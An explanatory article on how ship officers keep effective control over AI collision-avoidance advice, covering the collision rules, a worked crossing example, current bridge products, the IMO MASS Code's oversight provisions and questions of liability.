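# Human–AI teaming on the ship's bridge: keeping officers in effective control of AI recommendations

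## The ship's bridge and the systems that now give advice there

A ship's crew steers from the bridge, where they also watch the surrounding sea and follow the ship's progress along its planned route. Officers have worked there with radar since the middle of the twentieth century and with electronic charts since the 1990s. More recently, shipowners have begun installing software that detects other vessels in camera and radar data, works out which ones pose a collision risk and, in some products, recommends a turn or a change of speed. Human–AI teaming on the bridge concerns how the crew and this software should share the work.

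The officer on duty still decides on the manoeuvre and the master still answers for the ship, so much depends on how the officer can respond to a bad recommendation. Effective control means that the officer can understand a recommendation, check it, reject it and act otherwise while there is still time. Two ordinary merchant ships six miles apart can be seventeen minutes from collision, and in that time the officer may also have to answer a radio call and check a position.

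### People and watches

The master is the ship's captain and has overall responsibility for the ship at all times. The officer of the watch is the deck officer in charge of navigation for a set period, the watch, and acts for the master during it. On many merchant ships, three officers divide the day, each standing four hours on and eight off. On small coastal ships, two people, one of them often the master, alternate six hours on and six off. The law requires every ship to keep a continuous lookout by sight and hearing, usually done by a rating beside the officer. Near ports, a local mariner called a pilot comes aboard. The pilot knows the channels and tides and usually gives the steering orders, though the master can overrule them.

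At the start of a watch, the relieving officer reads the master's orders, checks the position and the traffic, and at night waits for their eyes to adjust to the dark. The officer then compares the ship's position with the planned route, follows the other vessels, answers the radio, keeps the log and calls the master when in doubt. *Adaptive Training for Nautical Rules of the Road* (2026), which presents a training system for the collision rules, lists what an officer reports to a captain who is off the bridge: the vessels that matter, their positions and motion, the risk of collision and a recommended action. An advisory system gives the officer nearly the same report, but the officer, unlike the captain, cannot ask a junior colleague how sure he is of it.

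Lookouts also do things outside their formal duties. In MarineLink's *Time to Rethink Watchkeeping* (2026), the human-factors consultant Douglas Owen points out that a bridge team shares an understanding of the passage plan, the weather and the traffic ahead. When the officer is preoccupied, a good lookout may compensate. Owen thinks a digital crew member would have to be very sophisticated to do the same.

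### What the instruments can and cannot show

Radar sends out radio pulses and times their echoes to find the distance and direction of whatever reflected them. The radar's computer also estimates an object's course and speed by tracking its echo for a few minutes. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the two common types of radar. S-band radar has a longer wavelength and works better in rain and snow. X-band radar is better for small targets because it can separate objects about 0.5 to 1 degree apart in direction, compared with 1 to 2.3 degrees for S-band. One degree spans about 190 metres at six nautical miles, so two fishing boats closer together than that can merge into a single echo. Waves also return echoes, which may hide a small boat. Rule 6 of the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions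 at sea, requires officers to allow for small vessels, ice and floating objects that radar may not detect at an adequate range (*COLREG*, 2026).

AIS is the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. It identifies the vessel behind a radar echo, and bad weather hardly affects it. Its positions come from satellite navigation, which Liu and colleagues report are accurate to about ten metres. They also list its weaknesses, which are interference, crews who switch it off, and false signals. Many small craft carry no AIS at all. An officer who looks only at AIS will therefore miss any vessel that is not transmitting and may see others in the wrong place.

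ECDIS, the electronic chart system, shows the ship's position, its route and the charted dangers around it, and can warn of shallow water ahead. It shows other vessels only if the crew overlays radar or AIS data. A false satellite position puts the ship's symbol in the wrong place on a chart that otherwise looks normal. Radar provides a check because it measures distances from the ship itself. If the radar image of a headland no longer lines up with the charted headland, something is wrong with the position. Looking out of the window is the other check, and when visibility allows, it lets an officer see a fishing boat's deck lights or a yacht with no electronics.

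### The steering rules

Rule 7 requires every vessel to use all available means to determine whether risk of collision exists, and to treat any doubt as risk. The classic sign is an approaching ship whose compass bearing does not appreciably change. The rule also forbids assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information.

Rule 8, printed in full in NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, governs the manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Action must be positive, taken in ample time, and large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or radar. The officer should avoid a series of small alterations. With enough sea room, a turn alone may be best, provided it does not lead to a close approach with another ship. The officer may also slow or stop, including to gain time to think, and must keep checking that the action is working until the other ship is past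 and clear.

When two power-driven ships cross with a risk of collision, Rule 15 requires the ship with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side to keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead. This ship is the give-way vessel, and Rule 16 requires it to take early and substantial action. The other ship, the stand-on vessel, must at first hold its course and speed under Rule 17 so that the give-way vessel can predict its movements. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not acting properly, and it must manoeuvre once the give-way vessel alone can no longer prevent the collision. If it manoeuvres while doing so is still optional, it should avoid turning to port (left) for a ship on its own port side.

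These roles apply only when ships are in sight of one another. When fog hides them from each other, neither ship stands on, and the officers of a ship that detects another by radar alone must judge the risk of collision and act in ample time to avoid it.

None of these rules specifies a distance or a number of minutes. "Ample time" means something different in the North Pacific than in the Singapore Strait, and officers learn the difference by standing watches, but a programmer has to write down a figure.

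### One crossing encounter

The figures most systems use are the closest point of approach, or CPA, which is the smallest distance at which two ships will pass if neither manoeuvres, and the time left until then, the TCPA. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to own ship and **v** its velocity relative to own ship. Then

TCPA = −(**r**·**v**)/|**v**|²

and the CPA is the length of **r** + **v** × TCPA. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* (2026) gives the same formula and sets the TCPA to zero when the relative velocity is zero, since two ships on the same course at the same speed never get any closer.

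Suppose own ship steers north at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). Another ship, six miles to the north-east (bearing 045°), steers west at 15 knots. In (east, north) coordinates, **r** is (4.24, 4.24) miles. The other ship's velocity is (−15, 0) knots and own ship's is (0, 15), so **v** is (−15, −15) knots. Then **r**·**v** is −127.3 and |**v**|² is 450, so the TCPA is 0.283 hours, or 17 minutes, and the CPA is zero.

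From own ship's bridge the other vessel stays at 045° the whole way in, getting larger. It is on the starboard side, so own ship must give way. What the officer can do about it, and what may upset the plan, is easy to compute if one pretends that ships turn and change speed instantly:

| What happens | CPA in nautical miles | How the ships pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both ships hold course and speed | 0 | They collide |
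| Own ship turns 30° to starboard at 6 miles | 1.55 | Own ship passes astern |
| Own ship makes the same turn at 3 miles | 0.78 | Own ship passes astern |
| Own ship turns 30° to port at 6 miles | 1.55 | Own ship crosses ahead |
| Own ship turns 30° to starboard at 6 miles and the other ship halves its speed | 0.43 | Own ship passes astern |

A turn to port gives the same CPA as a turn to starboard, but it takes own ship across the other's bow, which the give-way ship should avoid under Rule 15. CPA alone doesn't show this difference. *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach* defines a signed version, positive on one side and negative on the other, for cases where the side matters. Delaying the turn by eight and a half minutes also halves the passing distance it would give, before allowing for the time a large ship takes to swing.

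### From detection to recommendation

An advisory system is a bridge system that warns or recommends but leaves the manoeuvre to the officer. It processes the crossing encounter in five steps, and a mistake at one step carries into all the later ones.

The system starts by detecting targets in radar echoes, AIS messages and often camera images, where a neural network marks anything that looks like a vessel. The obvious failure is missing a small craft. *Lloyd's Register Live Trials Orca AI's Navigation Technology Onboard Vessel* (MarineLink, 2026) describes a trial in which Lloyd's Register, the ship classification society, tested Orca AI's camera-based system on a feeder containership during a five-day voyage from Gioia Tauro to Marsaxlokk. *AI at Sea* (Reiner, 2026) reports 98.6% recall and 94% precision over 739 targets, which means the system missed about one real target in seventy and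 about one in seventeen of its detections was false. These are good figures for one Mediterranean voyage, but they are averages that do not distinguish a missed tanker, which radar and AIS would show anyway, from a missed rowing boat, which perhaps nothing else on the bridge would show.

Next, the system must fuse its sensor data and classify what it has detected. It has to decide whether the echo at 045°, an AIS message from a named ship and a shape in the camera picture are the same object. If a spoofed AIS signal places the other ship one mile to the side of its true line of approach, the computed CPA is one mile when the real one is zero. Designers have good reason to give AIS extra weight, because its positions are usually more precise than radar's, but this makes the error worse when the signal is false. Classification matters because the type of vessel can change which ship must give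 way. A cargo ship crossing from own ship's port side must give way, but if the vessel is a trawler with its nets out, own ship must keep clear. Some hazards also require the system to understand what a sight means, and Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, note that conventional systems do not interpret a flag that signals divers in the water, or a vessel on fire.

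To assess risk, the system computes CPA and TCPA for each target and compares them with limits set by the crew or the company. Wide limits produce alarms all day in a busy strait, and narrow ones leave little time to respond. The calculation is also sensitive to tracking errors. At six miles, a five-degree error in the other ship's tracked course moves the CPA in the example by about a quarter of a mile. The calculation also assumes that no ship turns. *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025) tries to improve on this by predicting the tracks of several ships together from their recent movements. In its worked scenario, the method flags two vessels that will pass 226 metres apart in 101.6 minutes. In that time either ship may reach a planned turn, slow for a pilot or meet a third vessel, so such an early warning is useful mostly as a reason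 to watch the pair.

The system then generates manoeuvres. Christensen and colleagues describe a common method, in which a computer simulates a limited set of course and speed changes and scores each by collision risk, penalties for breaking the COLREGs and the effort of the manoeuvre. It picks the one with the best score, which depends on how the designer weighted these terms. Officers also weight them differently. The software company Robosys and the Australian Maritime College compared courses set by people and by Robosys's system in a simulator. According to the company's strategy chief in MarineLink, the human choices varied with reaction time and appetite for risk, and the system's lay in the middle. Choosing a manoeuvre is harder when a third ship is involved. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) stresses that the COLREGs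 assign roles only between pairs of vessels. They give no ready answer to an officer who must give way to one ship and stand on for another, so any answer a system gives relies on its designer's judgement.

The recommendation on the screen, such as a turn to 030°, comes last. It depends on a forecast of how the other ship will behave during the turn, and that forecast can be wrong even when every sensor works. In the last row of the table, the other ship's officer gets nervous and halves speed just as own ship turns. The other ship then stays longer in the water that own ship meant to pass through, and the passing distance drops from 1.55 miles to 0.43. A recommendation that was right at six miles is also weaker at four, and the ships get closer while the officer reads and checks it.

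### How much the system does

Human-factors researchers still describe such systems with a scheme that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. It separates four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. The scheme improved on Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 scale, which had ten levels running from fully manual to fully automatic. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) traces that scale's history into shipping. A single scale suits a bridge badly because bridge systems automate different stages. An ordinary autopilot has long automated part of the action stage while leaving the whole decision to the officer, and a camera system automates detection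 but does not steer. The International Maritime Organization's four degrees of ship autonomy are coarser still. Every ship with decision support and a crew in control falls into the first degree, whether its software only sounds an alarm or plans a turn.

In the example, an alert would be a buzzer and a red symbol on the ship at 045°, with its CPA and TCPA. The system has acquired and analysed the information, and the officer works out what to do. A system with ranked options would list perhaps a 30° turn to starboard, a larger turn and a reduction of speed, each with its predicted passing distance. The officer still chooses, but is more likely to pick the option at the top of the list. A system that gives a single recommendation would show only the 30° turn. To judge it, the officer has to work out the alternatives unaided, which takes the same skill as deciding without the system and uses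 some of the time the system was meant to save.

With automatic execution, the system sends the new heading to the autopilot. It may do so only after the officer agrees, or it may do so unless the officer objects within a set time. If the officer is busy at the chart table and does not respond, the ship does not turn in the first case, but in the second it makes a turn that nobody has checked.

Human-factors researchers use the term "situation awareness" for what the officer has in mind at that moment. Zhang and colleagues give the standard definition, which has three levels: perceiving what is in the surroundings, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. In the example, the officer reaches level 1 by noticing a light at 045°. The officer reaches level 2 by understanding that a steady bearing means collision and that own ship must give way. Level 3 is foreseeing that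 a 30° turn will take the ship a mile and a half clear, but not if the other ship slows down. An officer who turns because the screen recommends it may have only the first level.

Officers can rely too much on automation in two ways. Automation complacency is checking a system less because it usually works, as when an officer stops scanning the horizon between alerts after a month of correct ones. Automation bias is following automated advice, or trusting its silence, despite other evidence, as when the lookout reports a faint light ahead and the officer discounts it because the display is clear. Officers can also use automation too little. According to MarineLink, the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch said in its annual report of July 2025 that people are poor monitors who find other things to do when under-stimulated, but that they can also be reluctant to use the functions that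 would alert them.

### Systems in service and on trial in late 2026

The products on sale span most of this range. Orca AI's watchkeeping system detects vessels by camera and draws the officer's attention to them. *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill*, in The Maritime Executive, reports that the shipowner Seaspan put the system on about 100 ships. In November 2025 Orca AI added Co-Captain, which lets ships share warnings of heavy weather, satellite interference and vessels without AIS. It has since launched BerthView, an aid for coming alongside, with the shipbuilder Samsung Heavy Industries, according to *Orca AI brings a sharper eye to berthing* (Bylett, 2026).

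The Indian company Accurate Industrial Controls launched Drishtipatha for workboats and yachts in December 2026. The system uses radar and needs no camera. It gives red, amber and green alerts with an audible alarm, and avoidance advice that the maker describes as compliant with the COLREGs. According to the company's release, *Accurate Launches 'Wheelhouse Co-Navigator' to Test Autonomy from Bridge* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), the helm stays with the crew. Wärtsilä's AIM, which researchers have tried with navigators in a simulator, goes further by drawing proposed course or speed changes on a display.

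Systems that can also carry out a manoeuvre are already reaching ordinary merchant ships. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that the Korean company Avikus has type approval from the classification society DNV for its navigation support system, and that its parent, HD Hyundai, fits the system as standard on new ships. Avikus is also studying a bridge that would be unmanned in light ocean traffic under the International Maritime Organization's new and still voluntary MASS Code. In 2025 the German maker Anschütz developed an automatic collision-avoidance system and tested it on more than 250 scenarios in waters such as the Kiel Fjord. Anschütz reported that every function performed excellently, but it did not give the error rates an officer would need to judge that claim. The same year, Robosys fitted its own autonomy software to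 a 26-metre crew boat for offshore wind farms.

Other tools give advice about fuel. In *Bringing AI on to the bridge* (Strong, 2026), Garry Noonan, innovation director of the shipowner Ardmore, describes AI speed and route recommendations that reach the company's bridges through hardware from the firm DeepSea. Typical advice is to slow slightly before an adverse current or to alter course an hour earlier than the crew would have. Noonan stresses fresh data, since a recommendation may otherwise reflect conditions from twenty minutes earlier. That delay is a nuisance on an ocean route, but it is longer than the entire crossing encounter described above, which lasts seventeen minutes.

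Ships use language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly for paperwork. Helm Operations began beta tests of an assistant called Admiral on 1 December 2026. According to MarineLink's *Helm Brings Agentic AI to Maritime Operations with Admiral* (2026), crews can speak to it, even offline, to log work and look up equipment records, and it asks for confirmation before it acts. It does not advise on avoiding collisions. Reiner considers generative AI useful for searching manuals and helping shore teams, but less mature than the other kinds of AI used at sea, with little hard evidence of results so far.

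Research has gone further than the products. In 2024, *COLREG 3*, a pre-study at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, explored whether models such as GPT-4 could form part of decision support for complex traffic. A year later, Christensen and colleagues used a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, to choose a cautious short manoeuvre from a set of pre-checked paths when something unusual appeared. They tested it on 40 harbour scenes and then on the water, with a remote operator who could take over at once by joystick. Models that answered in under ten seconds kept most of the understanding of slower ones. In the crossing encounter, the ships close by about 110 metres in ten seconds, which is negligible at six miles but significant in a harbour. However, the trial involved remotely supervised craft, and no language-model system appears to be advising watch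 officers on collision avoidance aboard merchant ships in regular service.

Generative-AI assistants and AI agents are already in use ashore. MarineLink's *MOL, IBM Japan Launch AI Platform for Vessel Operations* (2026) describes a platform that the Japanese shipping company MOL opened in July 2026, whose generative-AI assistant identifies risks to individual ships for the staff of MOL's safety centre. MarineLink's *ZeroNorth Launches Agentic AI Solution for Maritime Operations* (2026) covers the launch of Propel, whose AI agent deals directly with the ship's master. The agent drafts a voyage plan, corresponds with the master and revises the plan based on the replies, while a human operator ashore stays in the loop. A master may therefore discuss the route with an AI agent even if the ship's own bridge has no AI system.

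## What the law asks of the master and the officer of the watch

None of the collision rules mentions artificial intelligence. They place duties on a vessel and on the people who own and run it, and those people keep their duties whatever software the owner installs. An officer who makes the 30° turn in the crossing encounter because a screen recommended it is as responsible for that turn as one who worked it out by hand. In 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for ships on which software makes decisions. The code sets out in some detail what a person needs to oversee such software, but it does not cover most ships with advisory systems.

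### Duties that a recommendation does not remove

Irish Statute Book's *Merchant Shipping (Collision Regulations) (Ships and Water Craft on the Water) Order* (2012), which gives the COLREGs force in Irish law, prints Rule 2, on responsibility, in full. Under this rule, nothing in the COLREGs excuses a vessel, its owner, its master or its crew from the consequences of breaking the rules, or of neglecting a precaution that the ordinary practice of seamen or the special circumstances of the case may require. An officer who follows a correct AI recommendation to turn, but has posted no lookout in a fishing ground at night, may therefore still be at fault.

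The same rule requires regard for special circumstances, including the limitations of the vessels involved, that may make it necessary to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. Software that applies the steering rules correctly therefore meets only part of the COLREGs' requirements, although makers of advisory systems often describe their advice as compliant. Somebody still has to recognise when following those rules would cause a collision.

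Rule 5 requires a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means appropriate" to the conditions. The words "as well as" mean that a camera system adds to the officer's eyes and ears but does not replace them. The system is also arguably one of the available means, so an officer who switches off a working one because its false alarms are annoying may have to explain that decision.

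The STCW Convention, the international treaty on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, assigns these general duties to particular people. *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), issued by the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), reprints the rules as amended in 2010. The master must ensure that the watchkeeping arrangements are adequate. The officer of the watch has primary responsibility at all times for safe navigation and for complying with the COLREGs. A lookout may have no duty that would interfere with looking out. The officer may be the sole lookout only in daylight, after establishing without doubt that this is safe, and with help immediately available. Nobody may leave the bridge unattended, which is an obstacle for the unattended-bridge trials now under way.

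Several of the officer's tasks apply directly to AI advice, although their drafters had radar and autopilots in mind:

| Watchkeeping duty | What it means with an advisory system |
| --- | --- |
| Know how the navigational equipment works and take account of its limitations | Know which small craft the camera tends to miss, and in what weather |
| Take frequent compass bearings of approaching ships | Confirm that the ship at 045° stays at 045°, whatever CPA the screen shows |
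| Check the ECDIS position by an independent means | Compare the satellite position with radar before trusting advice based on it |
| Check that an avoiding action has the desired effect | Keep watching after the turn, in case the other ship slows down |
| Tell the master at once if in any doubt, but act immediately if safety requires it | Call the master about a recommendation that makes no sense, and do not wait for a reply if time is short |

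The duty to know a system's limitations is the hardest to perform, because an officer can take account only of limitations that someone has disclosed. Anschütz, for example, gave no error rates for its system.

Under the convention, the officer of the watch remains responsible after the master comes onto the bridge until the master specifically takes over and both of them understand this. If the watch is due to change during an avoiding manoeuvre, the handover has to wait until the manoeuvre is over. In both cases, responsibility passes between people who can each confirm what has happened. The convention has no corresponding procedure for handing a watch to software, so an officer who has mentally left the traffic to the system is still responsible for it.

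### The MASS Code and the road to binding rules

IMO began working on autonomous ships in 2018, when its safety, legal and facilitation committees each started to examine how existing rules would apply, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code in London in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. The code is voluntary for now. Governments can try it out while IMO prepares a binding version, as IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) explains.

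IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships that are subject to SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and have systems for autonomous or remote operation. It applies only if the flag state, the country that registers the ship, considers compliance with the other applicable rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes passenger ships, warships and high-speed cargo craft. IMO also invites governments to apply the Code to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable.

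The Code applies to each function separately. If a ship with a full crew has one autonomous function, such as collision avoidance, the Code should apply to that function while the crew do everything else under the ordinary rules. The ship's certificate comes with a summary of which tasks people do and which software does, in normal operation and in emergencies. The designers must also make it possible to evaluate the expected workload of human operators.

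IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary Code first, start drafting the mandatory one in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations thought this unrealistic and suggested 2036. The working group acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious but kept to 2030 for adoption. It had no time to design the experience-building phase, so it left this to the committee's December 2026 session. Saudi Arabia had proposed including human–automation interaction in the Code, but the committee deferred this to the same phase. DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) notes that IMO can adopt the mandatory Code before the phase is finished. Binding rules on oversight could therefore arrive before there is much evidence on how officers oversee these systems.

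Under the Code, a human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, even when nobody is aboard, and must have the means to intervene. If crew or other people are aboard, the master should be there too. Otherwise, the master may work from a remote operations centre, a control room away from the ship. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible at any moment, and each needs enough time to learn the situation before taking over.

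A master ashore also keeps the master's traditional duties, which can be awkward to perform from shore. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, gives the example of the duty to help people in distress. The law of the sea requires states to impose this duty on masters, and a master ashore can perform it only if the ship can recover people from the water without a crew.

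### What oversight requires

Under the Code, the crew and remote operators who manage an autonomous ship should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs, supervise the system and verify its decisions "as appropriate", and intervene or override it if required. These abilities correspond closely to effective control, so the Code is a useful standard for advisory systems even where it does not apply.

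To understand the output "turn to 030°" in the crossing encounter, the officer needs to know which ship the turn is meant to avoid and the predicted passing distance. The Code's chapter on software calls for accurate, timely and unambiguous information, and for software that is transparent and explainable in all its decision-making. Read literally, the second requirement is very hard to meet with a neural network, since even its developers cannot trace why it marked one group of pixels as a boat and ignored another. Leite Neves da Luz proposes a more practical reading, in which the explanation need not reconstruct every computation as long as the person can judge whether the output is reliable in the conditions for which the system was designed.

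To supervise and verify a system, an officer needs some way to compare its output with the world. According to IMO, operators should be able to verify the accuracy of that output at any time during operations, with timely indicators of how the task is going. An officer can do this if the display shows the radar echo and the AIS position separately. If it shows only the fused symbol, the officer can see what the system concluded but has little on the screen to check it against. The qualification "as appropriate" leaves companies to decide which decisions to check. The Code is firmer about voyage plans, which the navigation system should not be able to use or change until the master has verified and approved them.

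To allow intervention, the Code requires an override that is simple to operate, immediate, and independent of the system it controls. A button in the navigation software's menu would not be independent, because the fault that caused the bad manoeuvre might also freeze the menu.

The crew should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to grasp the situation and take responsibility. Like the COLREGs, the Code gives no figure for ample time. Under the Code, crew are also expected to be always able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. This standard is demanding because anyone who takes over mid-manoeuvre needs some time to catch up while the ships keep moving.

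Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the Code, which defines autonomous equipment by its capacity to act without human intervention but also requires human oversight of it. She therefore doubts that a completely autonomous function can exist under the Code in practice. The two demands can coexist if "without human intervention" means only that the system can act alone, and oversight means that a person can still step in. An autopilot, for example, holds a course by itself, but the officer can still take the wheel. However, crews get less practice at stepping in as a company relies more on the system working alone.

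The MASS Code's oversight provisions also barely address how people behave once they have the means to check. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a summary of the oversight rule in the European Union's AI Act, includes awareness of possible over-reliance on AI outputs among the things that people overseeing high-risk systems need. The MASS Code's list of oversight abilities has no such item. A separate provision on watchkeeping calls for duties designed to maintain attentiveness but gives companies no guidance on how to do this.

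### Is an advisory system covered?

The Code's definitions are open to some dispute. Equipment is autonomous if its makers have designed and verified it to determine "control actions" without human intervention under specified conditions. A control action can be any of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's four stages, and an alert system automates at least the first two. The Code also lists situational awareness as a navigation function that can be autonomous on its own. On a literal reading, a camera that detects a ship and calculates its CPA is autonomous, and so is the tracking radar that merchant ships have carried for decades. The drafters can hardly have intended to include that radar.

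Other parts of the text suggest that a system that only advises does not make a ship a MASS. The preamble states that a ship becomes a MASS through autonomous or remote technology "augmenting or replacing functions otherwise performed by onboard crew", not through enhanced automation. Friedman, working from the late draft, concludes that a high degree of automation is not enough and that replacing the crew's functions is the main defining element. The word "augmenting" is broader than her summary, and a lawyer could argue that it covers a recommendation system. The condition about other rules is harder to meet. On a ship with a full watch and a system that only advises, the crew can comply with SOLAS, the COLREGs and the STCW Convention in the ordinary way, so the flag state has no reason to find those rules impracticable or insufficient.

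A purely advisory system on a conventionally crewed ship is therefore outside the Code. The flag state makes the final decision, and the result can change if the owner changes how the ship uses the system. If the software sends the 30° turn to the autopilot unless the officer objects within thirty seconds, it decides and acts on its own, even with an officer standing next to it. The Code may then apply to collision avoidance on that ship.

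A harder case is a company that keeps the same alert system but takes the lookout off the night watch because of it. The software hasn't changed, but it now does a crew member's job. The company could not choose the Code over the COLREGs for convenience, because the Code requires compliance with the COLREGs, including Rule 5.

### Equipment and class rules outside the Code

An advisory system outside the Code is still subject to the rules for ordinary ships, but these were mostly written for other equipment. SOLAS chapter V, on safety of navigation, lists the instruments that ships of different sizes must carry, such as radar, AIS and electronic charts, and requires them to be of an approved type. An AI adviser is not on that list, so an owner can't use one to replace required equipment such as radar.

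The Code's footnotes list existing standards for software. These include IMO's guideline on software quality and human-centred design for electronic navigation, its guidelines on cyber risk, and international technical standards for integrated navigation systems and for the data links between instruments. The footnotes also list requirement E22 on computer-based systems, from the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), whose members inspect most of the world's merchant tonnage. Which of these apply to a particular product depends on what it connects to. Fewer are likely to apply to a tablet that only displays camera detections than to software that feeds headings to the autopilot. Separate IMO standards govern bridge displays and alerts.

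A maker can also seek type approval from a classification society, as Avikus did from DNV. Approval shows that the product met the requirements it was tested against. A buyer needs to check whether those requirements covered how officers respond when the advice is wrong, since software can pass every technical test and still make it easy for officers to follow bad advice.

International rules also require the shipping company to maintain a safety management system, a set of procedures that must preserve the master's overriding authority. In practice, a company that installs an advisory system should tell its officers when to use it, train them on its weaknesses and make clear that nobody ashore will penalise them for reasonably rejecting its advice.

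### Liability of the owner and the maker

As Leite Neves da Luz explains, the Code deals with operational responsibility, meaning who must run the ship safely. It does not settle civil or criminal liability after a collision. It comes closest to addressing the software's maker in a provision that software should be auditable and traceable to the entities that develop, deploy or operate it. That would help investigators find the company behind a faulty recommendation, but it gives the injured party no claim against that company.

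Rule 2 of the COLREGs names owners, masters and crew, but not equipment makers. National law and contracts determine the liability of everyone else. In a civil claim, the owner is usually liable for the crew's negligence, and its insurer pays. The owner may then try to recover money from the maker, but generally has to prove a defect or a breach of the sales contract. This is difficult when the product's manual requires the officer to verify everything. Criminal liability falls more directly on individuals. After the Solong collision in 2025, prosecutors put the ship's master on trial.

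IMO members have started to discuss alternatives. According to IMO, one state raised possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy during the May 2026 session. A claimant would then not need to prove fault, so it would matter less whether the officer, the owner or the software had made the mistake. IMO's Legal Committee is following its own road map on autonomous ships. None of this would automatically apply to a crewed ship with an advisory system, the kind most officers will encounter first.

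The voluntary Code may still affect such cases. Leite Neves da Luz expects that practice under the Code may shape what governments and the industry regard as reasonable. If so, a court could compare a confusing advisory display with the Code's oversight provisions, even though the ship never needed a MASS certificate.

### Responsibility without control

Critics can argue that this arrangement makes the officer a scapegoat, because the owner chooses the system and the maker decides what it displays, but the officer carries the blame. Leite Neves da Luz calls the underlying problem a "capability gap", in which a person has operational responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention to discharge it. The EU's data protection supervisor makes a similar point about automated decisions in general, warning that adding a human to the process does not in itself ensure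 better outcomes and should not serve to deflect accountability for the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025).

The objection is fairer on some bridges than on others. Suppose the false AIS signal makes a collision course look like a safe pass on two ships. On the first, the officer has seventeen minutes, a clear night, a compass and a display that shows the radar echo separately from the AIS symbol. It is reasonable to say that an officer who doesn't look out, take a compass bearing or check the radar echo has neglected the watch. On the other ship there is fog, the display fuses the echo and the AIS signal into a single symbol, and the system detects its error only at three miles, with eight and a half minutes left and a radio call coming in. The officer on this ship has the same legal duty but far less chance of performing it. Punishing that officer also leaves the display unchanged for the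 next watch.

The opposing argument is that sharing blame with the system's maker would weaken the duty to check. Taking bearings of ships that the system has already cleared is tedious and nearly always confirms what the screen shows. If officers expected the maker to carry part of the blame, some would take fewer bearings. The law on pilots supports this argument. A pilot has local knowledge, but AMSA's text is explicit that having one aboard does not relieve the master or the officer of their duties. It isn't obvious why advice from software should be a better excuse than advice from a pilot.

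Comparing an AI system to a pilot has limits, however, because an officer can question a pilot and hear hesitation in the answer. Fear of prosecution is also most effective at deterring deliberate choices, and an officer who slips into automation complacency has not chosen to accept the legal risk.

Liability may even push officers to follow the AI's recommendations, which is a bad incentive when the recommendations are wrong. If an officer rejects a recommendation and a collision follows, the log shows that the ship had a warning. An officer who follows bad advice can at least say that the system recommended it. Rule 2 does not excuse following bad advice, but an officer who rejected the recommendation may well expect harsher treatment from an employer.

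Rule 2 holds the owner, the master and the crew to their own obligations at the same time. An owner's failure to train an officer, for example, does not excuse the officer from looking out of the window. The rule therefore does not support the assumption, in the argument about shared blame, that any blame the maker takes on is taken off the officer. Making owners and makers answer for displays that hide the evidence could leave the officer's duty to check intact, and it would put pressure on the only people who can change the display. This seems the stronger position, provided that courts judge officers by what a competent person could have done with the information and time available.

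Investigators need records to judge an officer's conduct. Under the Code, ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct both automated and human decisions. This requirement doesn't cover advisory systems outside the Code, and the ship's ordinary voyage data recorder may not capture why the software recommended a turn or when the recommendation first appeared. An owner who wants its officers judged fairly could require a log of this information when buying the system.

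## View one: the officer decides and the system only advises

If the officer of the watch is accountable for a manoeuvre, the simplest arrangement is for the officer to choose it too. Under this view, the AI system only advises, and the ship does not manoeuvre until the officer decides it should. This is the most conservative of four views on how to divide the work between officer and system, and the closest to how most bridges run today.

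### Why the decision should stay with the officer

If software chose the manoeuvre, the officer would be legally responsible for a decision they had not made. Officers who make the choice themselves are also well placed to notice when a plan stops working. In the crossing encounter, the officer who chose the 30° turn knows that it was meant to pass a mile and a half astern of the other ship and can watch for that ship slowing down, whereas one who only watched the turn would first have to work out what it was for.

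Officers also know things that no sensor reports. The chief engineer may have warned the bridge that the engine is running badly, or the officer may know that a local ferry always turns at the next buoy. *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022) describes simulator trials at Chalmers in which one navigator said that experienced officers keep asking themselves what would happen if the engine stopped. He thought that following the software's suggestions could take a ship into a situation its crew could not handle.

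Officers also use seamanship, the practical judgement of a competent mariner. Rule 8 of the COLREGs requires them to take avoiding action with due regard to good seamanship, but does not define it. The navigators at Chalmers all said they could recognise it, though they defined it differently, and all agreed that an algorithm could not have it.

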